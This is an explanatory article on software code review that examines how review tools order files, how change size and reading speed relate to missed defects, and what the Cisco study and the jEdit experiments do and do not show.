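# File order, change size and defect detection in software code review

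## How code changes are reviewed and how missed defects are counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before the project accepts it. Companies and open-source projects rely on it to catch defects, keep code maintainable and spread knowledge of the code through a team. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones, though some of that gap may reflect which changes people choose to leave unreviewed.

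Reviewers also miss defects, and their chance of catching one may depend on how much else is in the change and where the file containing it appears in the list. Neither changes the defect itself. A wrong comparison sign is just as wrong in a change of 2,000 lines as in one of 50, or in the thirtieth file as in the first. If size and position do affect detection, some defects reach users because of where a file's name placed it in the list, or because a colleague combined two tasks in one change.

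### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose a small web shop wants to accept gift cards. A developer edits five files:

- `api/checkout.py`, which takes the customer's order
- `config.yaml`, which holds settings such as the highest value of a card
- `payments/giftcard.py`, a new file that keeps track of card balances
- `payments/refund.py`, which returns money to customers
- `tests/test_giftcard.py`, which checks the new code automatically

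A change is a set of edits that a developer submits for review as one unit. GitHub calls it a pull request, and GitLab calls it a merge request. Its size is the number of files or lines edited, for example five files or 240 lines. A change can be large by one measure and small by the other, since renaming one function can edit forty files but only one line in each.

A colleague reviews the change as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, file by file. GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* explains that the diff shows only the changed parts of each file by default, and that the reviewer can expand the unchanged code around them twenty lines at a time. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to take one file at a time, comment on particular lines, and mark each finished file as "Viewed", which collapses the file and advances a progress bar.

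Our reviewer comments on one line of `payments/giftcard.py`, asking what happens when the balance is exactly zero, and submits the review with the verdict "Request changes". (The other verdicts on GitHub are "Approve" and "Comment".) The author fixes the line and replies, the reviewer approves, and the author merges the change into the main code. Yang and colleagues describe the same process in general terms, with steps for creating the change, assigning reviewers, commenting, revising, approving and merging.

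Very little of this process requires anyone to read the code. A tick in the "Viewed" box shows only that someone clicked it. On GitHub, a request for changes blocks a merge only if the project has set a rule requiring it, and repository owners can merge without any approval.

Suppose the reviewer approved the change but missed a defect they could have caught. The new gift-card file stores balances in cents, but the refund file adds refunds to those balances in whole euros. Each file looks correct on its own. This is a delocalized defect, meaning that a reader can find it, or find it easily, only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code.

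### The order that file paths impose

Most tools order the five files by path, meaning the names of the folders that lead to a file followed by the file's own name. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) point out in *First Come First Served* that the vast majority of review tools group a change by file and sort the files alphabetically. Every reviewer therefore sees `api` before `payments`, and `payments` before `tests`, in every change.

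Review tools differ in how they order files. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes the usual order on GitHub as alphabetical by path. In its survey of 1,355 developers, about 70% of those who answered a question about their preferred review platform named GitHub, and 14% named GitLab. As announced in GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview experience* (2025), the navigation panel beside the diffs on a redesigned review page began to list folders before loose files at the same level. GitHub (2026) made the redesigned page the default for all users but let them switch back to the old one. The announcement of the new ordering covers only the panel. If the diffs still follow plain path order, a file such as `config.yaml` could be last in the panel but second among the diffs.

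GitLab once had a mismatch of this kind. In the example given in GitLab's bug report *Merge request file order inconsistent with sidebar listview*, the diffs began with `file2.h` and the sidebar began with `src/file.h`. Bajao, in *Sort merge request diff files directory first*, proposed sorting the diffs themselves by folder and storing each file's position when GitLab creates the diff. Merge requests now appear to list folders first, since another GitLab bug report, *UX*, complains that the page for a single commit still uses a different order.

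The open-source review tool Gerrit lists the commit message (the author's description of the change) first, as if it were a file. Its sorting code then orders files by path, except that a C or C++ header file, which declares what its companion file contains, comes before that companion (Gerrit, 2016). The frontend changes that Gerrit lists for version 3.14, released in 2026, do not include a change to this rule.

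For the gift-card change the defaults give these lists:

| Place | GitHub (diffs) | GitLab | Gerrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `api/checkout.py` | `api/checkout.py` | commit message |
| 2 | `config.yaml` | `payments/giftcard.py` | `api/checkout.py` |
| 3 | `payments/giftcard.py` | `payments/refund.py` | `config.yaml` |
| 4 | `payments/refund.py` | `tests/test_giftcard.py` | `payments/giftcard.py` |
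| 5 | `tests/test_giftcard.py` | `config.yaml` | `payments/refund.py` |
| 6 | | | `tests/test_giftcard.py` |

So the settings file is second on one platform and last on another, and nobody at the web shop decided either.

Reviewers can depart from the default file order by jumping between files in the panel, and on GitLab.com a colleague can send a link that puts a chosen file at the top. Gerrit's *Review UI* recommends using the column of change sizes to quickly find the files with the most modifications, which are probably the most relevant. GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview* (2025) introduced an optional view, for customers on some paid plans, in which an AI model groups related edits.

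Because files are listed alphabetically by path, those near the end of the list differ in kind from those near the start. Fregnan and colleagues note that test files, for example, tend to come last and to attract fewer comments. A researcher who simply compares early files with late ones is therefore partly comparing production code with tests.

### Counting what reviewers miss

Review effectiveness is the share of the defects present that reviewers find, and review efficiency is the number of defects they find per hour. If a change has ten defects, a reviewer who finds six in two hours has an effectiveness of 60% and an efficiency of three defects an hour. One who finds four in half an hour is less effective, at 40%, but more efficient, at eight an hour. A claim that a practice "improves review" could refer to either measure, and a practice that raises one can lower the other.

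Review effectiveness, the share of defects that reviewers find, is hard to measure because nobody knows how many defects a real change contains. Experimenters therefore plant known defects, called seeded defects, and count how many reviewers miss. They can also move the same defect to a different file, or put it into a larger change, and randomly assign participants to the versions. Unlike other measures, this lets them attribute a difference in detection to what they changed.

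Deciding whether a reviewer found a defect still takes judgement. In their experiment with 106 developers, Fregnan and colleagues counted a defect as found only if a participant left a remark close to it that clearly described it. One author classified the remarks and a second checked the results. A participant who noticed the defect but thought it too trivial to mention was therefore counted as missing it. A bigger limitation is that the experimenters choose the defects, so a result for a forgotten boundary check may not hold for a security hole or for the cents-and-euros mistake. Reviewing unfamiliar code for an hour on a stranger's website is also not much like reviewing a colleague's work.

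Review comments from real projects are another source of evidence. They are plentiful and come from people doing their ordinary jobs, but most changes receive none. Of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected from 138 popular Java projects, only 26,685, about 12%, had any review comments from a human. The record doesn't show why a file has no comments. The reviewer may have read it closely and found nothing worth writing down, read it and missed a serious bug, or never scrolled that far. A comment doesn't always indicate a defect either, since reviewers also ask questions and object to names.

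Some of the noise in comment counts favors early files. A reviewer who sees a repeated mistake will often point out only its first appearance and ask the author to fix it everywhere, which gives early files extra comments even when late files get just as much attention. Fregnan and colleagues found this habit in eight of 100 randomly chosen pull requests, so it cannot account for much, but it biases the counts in the same direction as a real position effect. They also discarded comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion thread, because replies lead to more replies regardless of the file's position.

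The remaining approach is to follow each file after the merge. If the next change to it is a bug fix, researchers presume that the reviewers missed a defect, which they call a latent bug. The advantage is that these are real defects that somebody thought worth fixing. But the presumption can be wrong, because the fix may repair something much older than the reviewed change, or something that broke because another file changed. The method also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet, and bugs come to light sooner in heavily used code than in code that rarely runs. In the gift card example, the first customer to return a purchase would expose the mistake, and the developer might well fix it by changing `payments/giftcard.py` and not `payments/refund.py`. A study that located the missed defect by file would then place it third in GitHub's list, although someone reading in that order could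 only have seen the contradiction on reaching the fourth file.

### Odds are not probabilities

Many results on these questions are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They come from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a reviewer found a defect.

If 75 of 100 reviewers find the defect in one version of a change, and 50 of another 100 find it in a second version, the probabilities of finding it are 0.75 and 0.50. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p* / (1 − *p*), so the odds are 75 to 25, or 3, for the first version and 50 to 50, or 1, for the second. The odds ratio of the second version to the first is 1/3. The same result can be accurately described as 67% lower odds of finding the defect, a probability that is a third lower, or a drop of 25 percentage points in that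 probability.

The same odds ratio can also mean different drops in the detection rate, depending on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 1/3 lowers a detection rate of 90% to 75%, and a rate of 20% to about 8%. Odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities only for rare events, and detection is usually not rare in experiments with seeded defects. Fregnan and colleagues reported 64% lower odds of finding one defect. Rahman and colleagues confused odds with probability when they wrote that developers were "64% less likely" to detect defects in the last file, which would be a considerably larger effect.

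### Two proposed causes

Fregnan and colleagues draw on psychology to suggest why a file's position might matter. The American Psychological Association's dictionary defines attention decrement as the tendency to pay less attention to items that come later in a sequence, and so to remember them less well. The researchers also cite a 1973 experiment on how people form impressions, in which Hendrick, Costantini and colleagues judged attention decrement the most feasible explanation of why people best remember what they learn first. Most reviewers start at the top of the list, so the last files would get the least attention. However, forming an impression is a different task from checking a refund calculation, so the effect may not carry over to code review.

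The second candidate is working memory, the short-term store in which people keep information while they use it. Its capacity varies from person to person but is always limited (Fregnan and colleagues cite a 2010 article by Cowan for this). To catch the gift-card mistake, a reviewer has to keep "balances are in cents" in mind while reading another file. On this explanation, reviewers may deplete the store on the first files and have too little left for the last. But a limit on how much someone can hold at once is not a supply that runs down. An effect of file position would require something like such a supply, or at least that the early files keep taking up room. Limited capacity therefore explains more directly why large changes would be hard to review than why late files would be.

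If reviewers' attention fades as they move down the file list, they should miss more defects of every kind in late files, including those visible in a single line. If limited memory is the main cause, the additional missed defects should be mostly delocalized ones, and the distance between two related files should matter more than their distance from the top of the list.

Fatigue may also cause reviewers to miss defects in later files. Ariga and Yokosawa (2005), in *The transitions of time-dependent performance in a task*, describe the vigilance decrement, a decline in performance during a prolonged task. This decline depends on time spent, whereas attention decrement depends on position in a sequence, but the two are hard to tell apart when a reviewer reads from top to bottom, because the last file in the list is also the last one read. Fregnan and colleagues suggest attention decrement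 and working memory as plausible explanations, but their study was not designed to separate them. A reviewer may also run out of time before the end of the list.

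## Reading speed, the Cisco study and the 400-line rule

Developers often hear that a change should stay under 400 lines, and preferably under 200, and that a reviewer should read no more than about 400 lines an hour. Both limits come mainly from a study of one product team at Cisco, published in 2006 by a company that sells review software. Advice about how fast to read code is thirty years older.

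### Reading rates in formal inspections

In the 1970s, IBM reviewed code in meetings. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a team of about four people: a moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each studied the material alone before the meeting, where one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased every piece of logic aloud at least once while the group looked for errors.

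For code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He also advised against sessions of more than two hours, because most teams became worse at detecting errors after that and recovered after doing something else for a while. These figures imply about 300 lines per session, although Fagan did not state a size limit.

Fagan meant the rates as conservative starting points for scheduling work on systems software, such as operating systems, and expected projects to replace them with figures from their own history. Inspections of ordinary applications went much faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspected the code of a 4,439-statement program at 539 statements an hour. The design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand statements, 82% of the 46 eventually found. Testing found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. In one systems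 project the corresponding share was about two-thirds, despite the slower pace Fagan recommended for such work. The programs and teams differed, so these results don't justify reading quickly, but a rate in lines per hour is clearly of little use without knowing the kind of code.

The Aetna figure estimates review effectiveness, because it divides the errors found in inspection by all the errors eventually found. Bell Labs used later test results similarly in *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), which relates effort per thousand lines to effectiveness across several hundred code inspections. That model, too, was used to recommend reading rates.

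Reading rate and workload are separate, since a reviewer can read a long document slowly. The early evidence on workload comes from Raz and Yaung (1997), who studied design inspections in industry. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, report that Raz and Yaung found support for more effective detection when the workload was smaller. Detection effectiveness is the right outcome to measure. But reading a design is different from reading a diff, so smaller workloads might also help in code review, but no specific line limit could be taken from the study.

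### 2,500 reviews at Cisco

The Cisco study appeared in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book by Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software. Cohen summarized it in the AgileConnection article *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software MeetingPlace before it entered version control. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines of code, an average of 1,280 lines per review. This is more than three times the maximum Cohen later recommended, so either very large reviews were common or a few enormous ones raised the average.

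The developers used Code Collaborator, a review tool that Smart Bear sold, and the company analyzed and published the data. Smart Bear had more to gain from the book's claim that reviewing with the tool is as effective as formal inspections and much faster than it did from any particular size limit, though a precise limit is good publicity. It had no comparison group for the claim about the tool.

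Code Collaborator recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects that reviewers logged, but the logged defects proved unreliable. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which draws on the book's chapter on the study, the analysts therefore drew 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. (Cohen's article mentions a random sample of 300 only for reviews whose authors had annotated their code, so either there were two samples of the same size or one description is inaccurate.) The analysts counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer comment could count as much as a fix that prevented a crash.

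On this count, reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but they found none in 61% of the reviews. In the rest, the rate was spread fairly evenly between 10 and 130. The largest case study of code review therefore bases its conclusions about defects on the roughly 117 reviews in which reviewers found any.

Cohen plotted defect density (defects found per thousand lines) against the size of the change in lines. Density was high for changes below 200 lines, often several times the average, and fell steeply above that. He wrote in his article that "200 LOC [lines of code] is a good limit; 400 is the absolute maximum". Conley quotes the book's conclusions, which give the same two numbers but recommend reviewing between 100 and 300 lines at a time.

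The second curve plots density against reading speed, and the recommended limit varies more here. The article calls 400 to 500 lines an hour about as fast as anyone should go, but its closing summary says 300 to 500. The book prefers less than 300 but still calls anything under 500 good. Unlike Fagan's, these line counts include comments. Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that it is important to count every line in code review because reviewers often find problems in comments. A rate of 400 lines an hour on Cohen's count is therefore slower than the same rate on Fagan's.

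Much of the support for the speed limit comes from the finding that defect density was below average in 87% of cases above 450 lines an hour. But 61% of reviews found nothing, so a clear majority of all reviews must have been below average. If the densities in the other reviews were spread evenly between 10 and 130, about two-thirds of all reviews fell below the average of 32. Assuming the 87% includes reviews that found nothing, it should be compared with that two-thirds rather than with a half, which means fast reviews still did worse than reviews overall, but by a smaller margin.

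From the limits of 400 lines per review and 400 lines an hour, Cohen concluded that a review should last no more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because reading 400 lines at or below the maximum speed takes at least an hour. He also took the agreement of his conclusion with other research on concentration as a sign that the study was credible, but dividing one limit by the other provides no new evidence.

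RhodeCode's *Code Review*, the documentation of a different review tool, nevertheless repeats the 100 to 300 lines and the 87%. Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* adds that a review within the company's limits should find 70–90% of the defects. The Cisco data cannot support that figure because they include only the defects that reviewers found, not the number they missed.

### What defects per line can mean

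Suppose a reviewer finds four defects in a 200-line change, or 20 per thousand lines, and then four in a 1,000-line change, or 4 per thousand. Defect density has fallen by 80%, and Cohen would interpret that as an equal fall in the reviewer's effectiveness.

Suppose the 200-line change contained five defects, so the reviewer found 80% of them. If the larger change has the same kind of code throughout, it contains 25 defects, and the reviewer found only 16%. But perhaps the developer wrote 200 lines of new refund logic and renamed a function on 800 other lines, where mistakes are rare. Then the larger change might also contain only five defects, in which case the reviewer again found 80%.

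| | 200 lines | 1,000 lines, similar code throughout | 1,000 lines, mostly renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Defects found | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Found per thousand lines | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Review effectiveness | 80% | 16% | 80% |

In general,

defects found per line = review effectiveness × defects present per line.

Cohen observed that reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes and attributed this to less effective review, which is correct only if large changes contain about as many defects per line as small ones. Fagan had used the same ratio to judge the code rather than the review, ranking a program's modules by errors found per thousand lines to identify the worst ones. He stated that this assumed inspections were about equally effective for every module. He reasoned that if inspectors catch half of all errors and find ten in a module, about ten remain.

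Cohen also used the ratio in Fagan's way. In the interview with Dr. Dobb's, he recommended using defect density to find risky code, since even a small edit to a high-density file is likely to introduce a bug. In the Cisco study, he interpreted low density in two ways. For large changes, he took it to mean that reviewers had missed defects. He reached a different conclusion about the roughly 15% of reviews in which the author had annotated the change beforehand, which found hardly any defects. Cohen considered whether the annotations had lulled the reviewers, but after examining the discussions he concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, which made the code cleaner. Conley found it more convincing that the reviewers had been lulled.

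He may well have been right about the large changes too. Reviewers probably don't read the last of 2,000 lines as carefully as the first of 50. But when the total number of defects is unknown, observational data fit both explanations, and more reviews of the same kind would not settle which is right. Baum and colleagues avoided this problem by seeding defects into small and large changes. Other researchers have compared how often bug fixes follow after changes with few files and changes with many files are merged.

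### How the ratio shapes the curves

Part of the size curve's steepness comes from measuring defects per thousand lines. One defect in a ten-line change is a density of 100 per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line change would need 100 defects to match it. In any change of 31 lines or fewer, a single defect puts the review above the Cisco average of 32. Very small changes therefore produce either zero or a high density, and the high values stand out on a chart.

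Cohen wrote that the data show exactly where the boundary lies between an acceptable amount of code and too much, but a curve of this shape can appear to have a boundary when there is none. If reviewers found two defects in every change, whatever its size, density would be 20 defects per thousand lines at 100 lines, 10 at 200, 5 at 400 and 2.5 at 800. The curve would drop steeply and then flatten, and most people would put the bend somewhere around 200 to 400 lines, although nothing about the reviewing changes there.

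The study's findings on speed make the size curve harder to interpret. Conley reports that the analysts found no discernible correlation between reading speed and the amount of code, and that they described the number of defects found per hour as constant across reviews. If both were strictly true, defect density could not fall as reviews got larger. A reviewer who reads 400 lines and finds 15 defects an hour would take half an hour to review 200 lines, finding 7.5 defects on average, and two hours to review 800 lines, finding 30. The density in both cases is 37.5 defects per thousand lines.

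These claims can't all be right, and the constant hourly rate is the one most likely to be wrong. The evidence for it was that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of size, but that shows only an upper limit, and the 61% of reviews that found nothing also fall under it. The book also notes that a few of the smaller reviews had especially high hourly rates (one defect found in a two-minute review is a rate of 30 an hour). Those few may account for much of the drop in the size curve.

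Another weakness of the speed curve is that finding defects takes time. Say two reviewers each need 20 minutes to read 200 lines. The first finds nothing and finishes, at 600 lines an hour. The second finds four defects, spends five minutes describing each, and finishes after 40 minutes, at 300 lines an hour. They read at the same pace and may have missed equally few defects, but on Cohen's chart the second appears to be a slower reader who found more.

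### Reading speed when later defects are known

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses better data on review speed than the Cisco study. The data come from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own designs and code before testing. They log their time, the size of their programs and the defects they find at each stage. Adding the defects found in review to those found later gives the total that the Cisco study lacked, except for defects that nobody ever found.

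The two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Better programmers might both read more slowly and find more defects, so a simple comparison of slow and fast reviews might not separate the effect of reading speed from that of skill. Kemerer and Paulk therefore controlled for developer ability and other features of the process, and review rate still made a significant difference. They used both regression and mixed models. Mixed models suit data in which the same person writes several programs, because they can give each programmer a separate baseline.

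This is considerably stronger evidence for slow reading than the Cisco curve, but adjusting for ability does not rule out every other explanation. The same programmer may read one program more slowly because it is visibly full of mistakes, or because logging them takes time. Checking one's own program, with the intention still fresh in mind, also differs from working out what a colleague meant.

This evidence is also about reading speed, so it supports a limit on size only if reviewers read large changes faster. At 200 lines an hour, a change of 1,000 lines takes five hours, which would run into a second day under Fagan's limit of two two-hour sessions a day. Few reviewers are likely to give one change that much time, so in practice they may hurry through a large one. The Cisco analysts, however, looked for a link between size and reading speed and did not find one.

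### More comments on larger changes

Even if reviewers miss more in large changes, they can also find more, as Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) reported in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*. They studied reviews on the mailing lists of six large projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. Developers email a change to the list, and reviewers reply by quoting it and writing their remarks beneath the relevant lines. The researchers counted one issue each time a reviewer's remark interrupted the quoted code.

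Doubling the size of a change from 17 to 34 lines was associated with 12% more issues found, after controlling for the project, the number of reviewers and the experience of the people involved. The number of issues found therefore rose far more slowly than the number of lines.

Suppose a hundred changes of 17 lines contain 100 defects, of which reviewers find 50. Suppose also that a hundred changes of 34 lines contain 200 defects, of which reviewers find 12% more than before, or 56. Effectiveness has then fallen from 50% to 28%. Baum and colleagues explain the result this way, saying that larger changes contain more defects but reviewers find a smaller share of them. The explanation is coherent, but it again depends on defects increasing roughly in proportion to lines. If the larger changes contained only 112 defects, effectiveness would still be 50%.

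The 12% is itself a rough figure. An issue need not be a defect. The researchers also left out every change that received no reply, because they did not count ignored changes as reviewed, and this can hide an increase in the number of issues found. If reviewers raised one issue each in 20 of 100 small changes and in 40 of 100 larger ones, and the other changes got no reply, the number of issues would double, but the average among changes with a reply would be one in both groups. Reviewers may therefore find rather more in larger changes than 12% suggests, and the loss of effectiveness would be smaller than in the earlier example.

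These data also cannot test the 400-line limit, because nearly all the changes that Rigby and colleagues measured would have counted as small at Cisco. The six projects expect contributions to be small. The median change reviewed before acceptance had between 11 and 32 changed lines, depending on the project, and in every project three-quarters of such changes had no more than 174.

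## The same kind of defect in a small and a large change: the jEdit experiment

The Cisco data don't show whether reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in large changes. Baum and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment, published in 2019, by putting the same kind of defect into a small change and a large one.

### Three changes to a text editor

The researchers picked three real changes from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor for programmers. The small change lets users rearrange the columns of the editor's file browser. Large change A moves various file tasks from an old mechanism for background work to a new one. Large change B lets users combine a whole-word search with a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. The two large changes already contained three defects between them, and the researchers seeded others.

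| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Separately displayed parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Lines displayed | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Delocalized defects among them | 1 | 2 | 3 |

"Large" is relative here. The researchers looked for changes with about as many files as the median commercial review, so seven files is a typical size for a commercial review.

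Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, finished all three reviews, in a median of 84 minutes. Most took part online, and 15 took part one at a time in a quiet room at their company. They worked in a browser tool that resembled ordinary review software, took as long as they liked, and reported only mistakes in what the code does, not in its style. None had contributed to jEdit.

On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. They also found fewer defects per hour in the large changes, 9.5 compared with 15.7, so the experiment did not show the constant hourly rate that the Cisco analysts described.

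Because the number of defects is known, these results also show how misleading defects per line can be. Participants found about 57 defects per thousand lines in the small change and 6.4 in change A, which is 89% fewer, but the share of defects they found was only 40% lower. The rest of the difference arose because the small change contained five times as many defects per line.

### Swapped arguments

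The overall averages compare different defects, and those in the small change may just have been easier to find. The researchers therefore based their formal test of size on a single type of mistake, in which a call to a method (a named piece of code) passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, the method that moves a column expects the old position first and the new position second, but the call supplies the new one first. This is a delocalized defect because the definition and the call are in different files. Change A contained two such swaps and change B none, so the test compares the 31-line small change with the 490-line change A and leaves out the 233-line change B.

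Half the participants reviewed change A before change B, and the other half after it. With two swaps in change A, that gives four comparisons:

| Swap in change A | Change A came | Found the swap in the small change | Found the swap in change A | Found only the small one | Found only the large one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 | before B | 19 of 25 (76%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |
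| Swap 2 | before B | 19 of 25 (76%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 11 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Swap 1 | after B | 19 of 25 (76%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 10 | 1 | 0.0059 |
| Swap 2 | after B | 19 of 25 (76%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 12 | 1 | 0.0017 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which suits data where each person faces both conditions. In the first row, nine people found both swaps and six found neither, so their results don't show which swap was harder to find. The other ten found only the swap in the small change. If the two swaps had been equally hard to find, each of these ten would have been just as likely to find only the one in the large change, and the chance of all ten finding only the one in the small change would have been 1/1,024, or about 0.001. All four p-values are well below 0.0125, the strictest threshold the researchers applied to allow for running four tests.

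However, the four rows are not independent, because each group of 25 people appears in two of them, with the same small-change results both times. Still, a fall from 76% to about 35% is large, and it is a fall in review effectiveness itself, not just in defects per line.

### What else differed between the changes

Everyone reviewed the small change first, because it also served as a warm-up, so participants may have been fresher for it. They were clearly tiring by the end, as they spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. Yet they found the swaps in change A about equally often whether it came before or after change B, so tiredness probably explains little of the gap. Practice would have helped on the large changes, since anyone who had just caught a swapped pair of arguments had reason to look for another.

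A more serious weakness is that the swaps were similar but not identical. They were in different code, and some swaps are easier to see than others. The one in the small change passes values named "to" and "from", in that order, to a method for moving something, which looks odd even before the reader checks the method's definition. A stricter test would put the same faulty call and definition into both changes and vary only the surrounding code. The comparison also uses only one small change and one large one. The large one was more complex as well as longer, and Baum and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of complexity and length.

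The researchers are also cautious about the cause. Large changes may overload reviewers, but reviewers may also read them faster or try less hard. Dividing the lines displayed by the average time gives a speed of roughly 220 lines an hour for the small change, 520 for change B and 1,230 for change A. At the speed of the small review, change A would have taken more than two hours, but participants spent an average of 24 minutes on it. Some of the extra speed is reasonable, because much of change A was code that had only moved. But evidence that slower reading finds more defects supports a limit on size only if people hurry through large changes, as these participants did.

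The experiment may have encouraged reviewers to stop early. Three cash prizes went to participants drawn at random from those with above-median efficiency, measured by defects found per hour rather than the share found. A reviewer who has found the easy defects in a 490-line change does better on that measure by stopping. Total time was the best predictor of how many defects a participant found, with about one more for every additional 15 minutes. However, reviewers caught just as many of the swaps in their second large review, which they did faster, and this doesn't fit an explanation based on speed.

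The experiment and the arithmetic give little support for a limit of 200 or 400 lines. Participants found 35% of the defects in the 233-line change and 35% in the 490-line change, though only the second exceeds Cohen's maximum of 400 lines. Baum and colleagues were surprised that the figures were so close, and wondered whether they had happened to choose changes of similar difficulty or whether effectiveness stops falling beyond a certain size.

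*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) reused the same three changes and defects to test whether checklists help developers at an Indian outsourcing company. The 67 developers in the analysis, most of whom did not regularly review code, found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B. This is a weak replication of the size effect. Participants who worked without a checklist, as everyone had in the original experiment, found 7.4% of the defects in the small change and 8.6% in change A. Developers found so few defects that neither the overall difference nor its absence in this group means much. Still, they found a smaller share of the defects in change B than in change A, although B is the shorter of the two, which is a reason not to treat the number of lines as a measure of difficulty.

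### Working memory and defects in two places

If large changes are hard because reviewers must keep too much in mind, people with more working memory should do better. At the end of the experiment, 45 participants took a working memory test in which they memorized letters while solving small sums. They scored one point for each letter they recalled correctly, up to 50.

Baum and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on pairs of people, to compare these scores with the number of defects each person found. Tau is 1 if the person with the higher score always found more defects, 0 if they found more as often as they found fewer, and −1 if they always found fewer. For all defects together, tau was 0.05 (p = 0.31). For delocalized defects it was 0.24 (p = 0.019), and for the other defects it was −0.01. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.24 means the person with the better memory found more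 delocalized defects in 62% of pairs.

The researchers call this association moderate in their abstract and "rather small" where they report it. On their scatter plot, a good working memory looks necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. Reviewers who spent more time, reviewed code regularly or took part at the company also tended to find more of them. Working memory can't be assigned at random, so the association may have other causes too.

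So memory seems to matter for delocalized defects, as expected. The average counts are consistent with this. Participants found 50% of the ordinary defects in the small change, 35% in change A and 41% in change B. For delocalized defects, the rate fell much more steeply, from 76% in the small change to 35% in change A and 21% in change B. Apart from the swaps, though, the changes contained different defects, whose difficulty is unknown.

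If large changes overload working memory, defect detection should drop the most among people with low memory scores when they go from a small change to a large one. The researchers tested for this pattern, a more direct check of the explanation, and found nothing close to statistical significance. Overload therefore remains a guess, although many participants scored near the maximum on the memory test, which makes such a pattern harder to detect.

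The result also does not support Fregnan and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers deplete their working memory on the first files, because each participant took the memory test only once, after all the reviews.

### A theory of which parts belong together

The two large reviews were also meant to test whether the order of the code matters. The orders came from a theory that Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli published in 2017 in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*.

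They first studied how reviewers move through files, logging 292 reviews at a company with about 20 developers in a tool that listed files alphabetically. The median review covered 11.5 files. Reviewers started with the first file in 53% of the sessions, whereas someone choosing at random among a dozen files would do so about 8% of the time. After that, reviewers followed the list less closely. Of 8,254 moves between files, 37% went to the next file in the list, and in 55% of the sessions the reviewer also opened files outside the change.

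A file's position is therefore only a rough guide to when someone reads it, at least in this company. The tool there was part of a programming environment, with links and search for jumping around. Reviewers using web-based tools may follow the list more closely. In the researchers' survey, 23 of 106 people who used web-based tools said they always continue with whatever the tool shows next, compared with one of 24 whose tool was part of their programming environment.

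To find out what a better order would be, the researchers interviewed 12 developers. Each received the parts of a real change on shuffled sheets of paper, sorted them into the best order for review while thinking aloud, and then explained why that order was better than another one. The survey, with 201 valid respondents, used abstract cases. In one, the method "blue" uses data from "green", and "purple" has no connection with either beyond being in the same package as "green". Not everyone answered every question. From these answers and earlier research on reading, the researchers derived six principles:

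1. Put related parts as close together as possible. In one question, 102 of 123 respondents preferred this and 14 preferred the opposite.
2. Provide information before the reader needs it. The survey did not ask about this directly, but 111 of 130 respondents gave a top rating to an order that shows a method before the code that calls it.
3. Where these two principles conflict, keep related parts together. Of the 108 respondents with a preference, 82 agreed.
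4. Treat a group of closely related parts as a single part when arranging the rest. In two questions, 35 and 38 of 50 respondents chose the order that did so.
5. Two parts are closest when both are visible on the screen at once. This came from remarks by participants.
6. Use rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible. An order with no sensible rule was among the worst for 112 of 130 respondents.

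Developers still seem to want something like this. In the more recent survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal, and 63.9% were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs. But these are all opinions about what helps. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed experienced developers can recognize a good order. They also cite a 1996 study by McNamara and colleagues in which readers who already knew the subject could learn more from a less coherent text, presumably because it made them think harder. An order that is very easy to follow might likewise make reviewers passive.

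To make the theory testable, the researchers defined when one order is better than another. They start from groups, each consisting of one part and all the parts related to it in a particular way, such as a method and everything that calls it. An order *matches* a group if all its members are next to each other, with nothing unrelated in between. If *M*(*t*) is the set of groups that order *t* matches, then

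*t*₁ is better than *t*₂ if *M*(*t*₁) contains everything in *M*(*t*₂) and more, or if the two sets are equal and every group is arranged at least as well inside *t*₁ as inside *t*₂.

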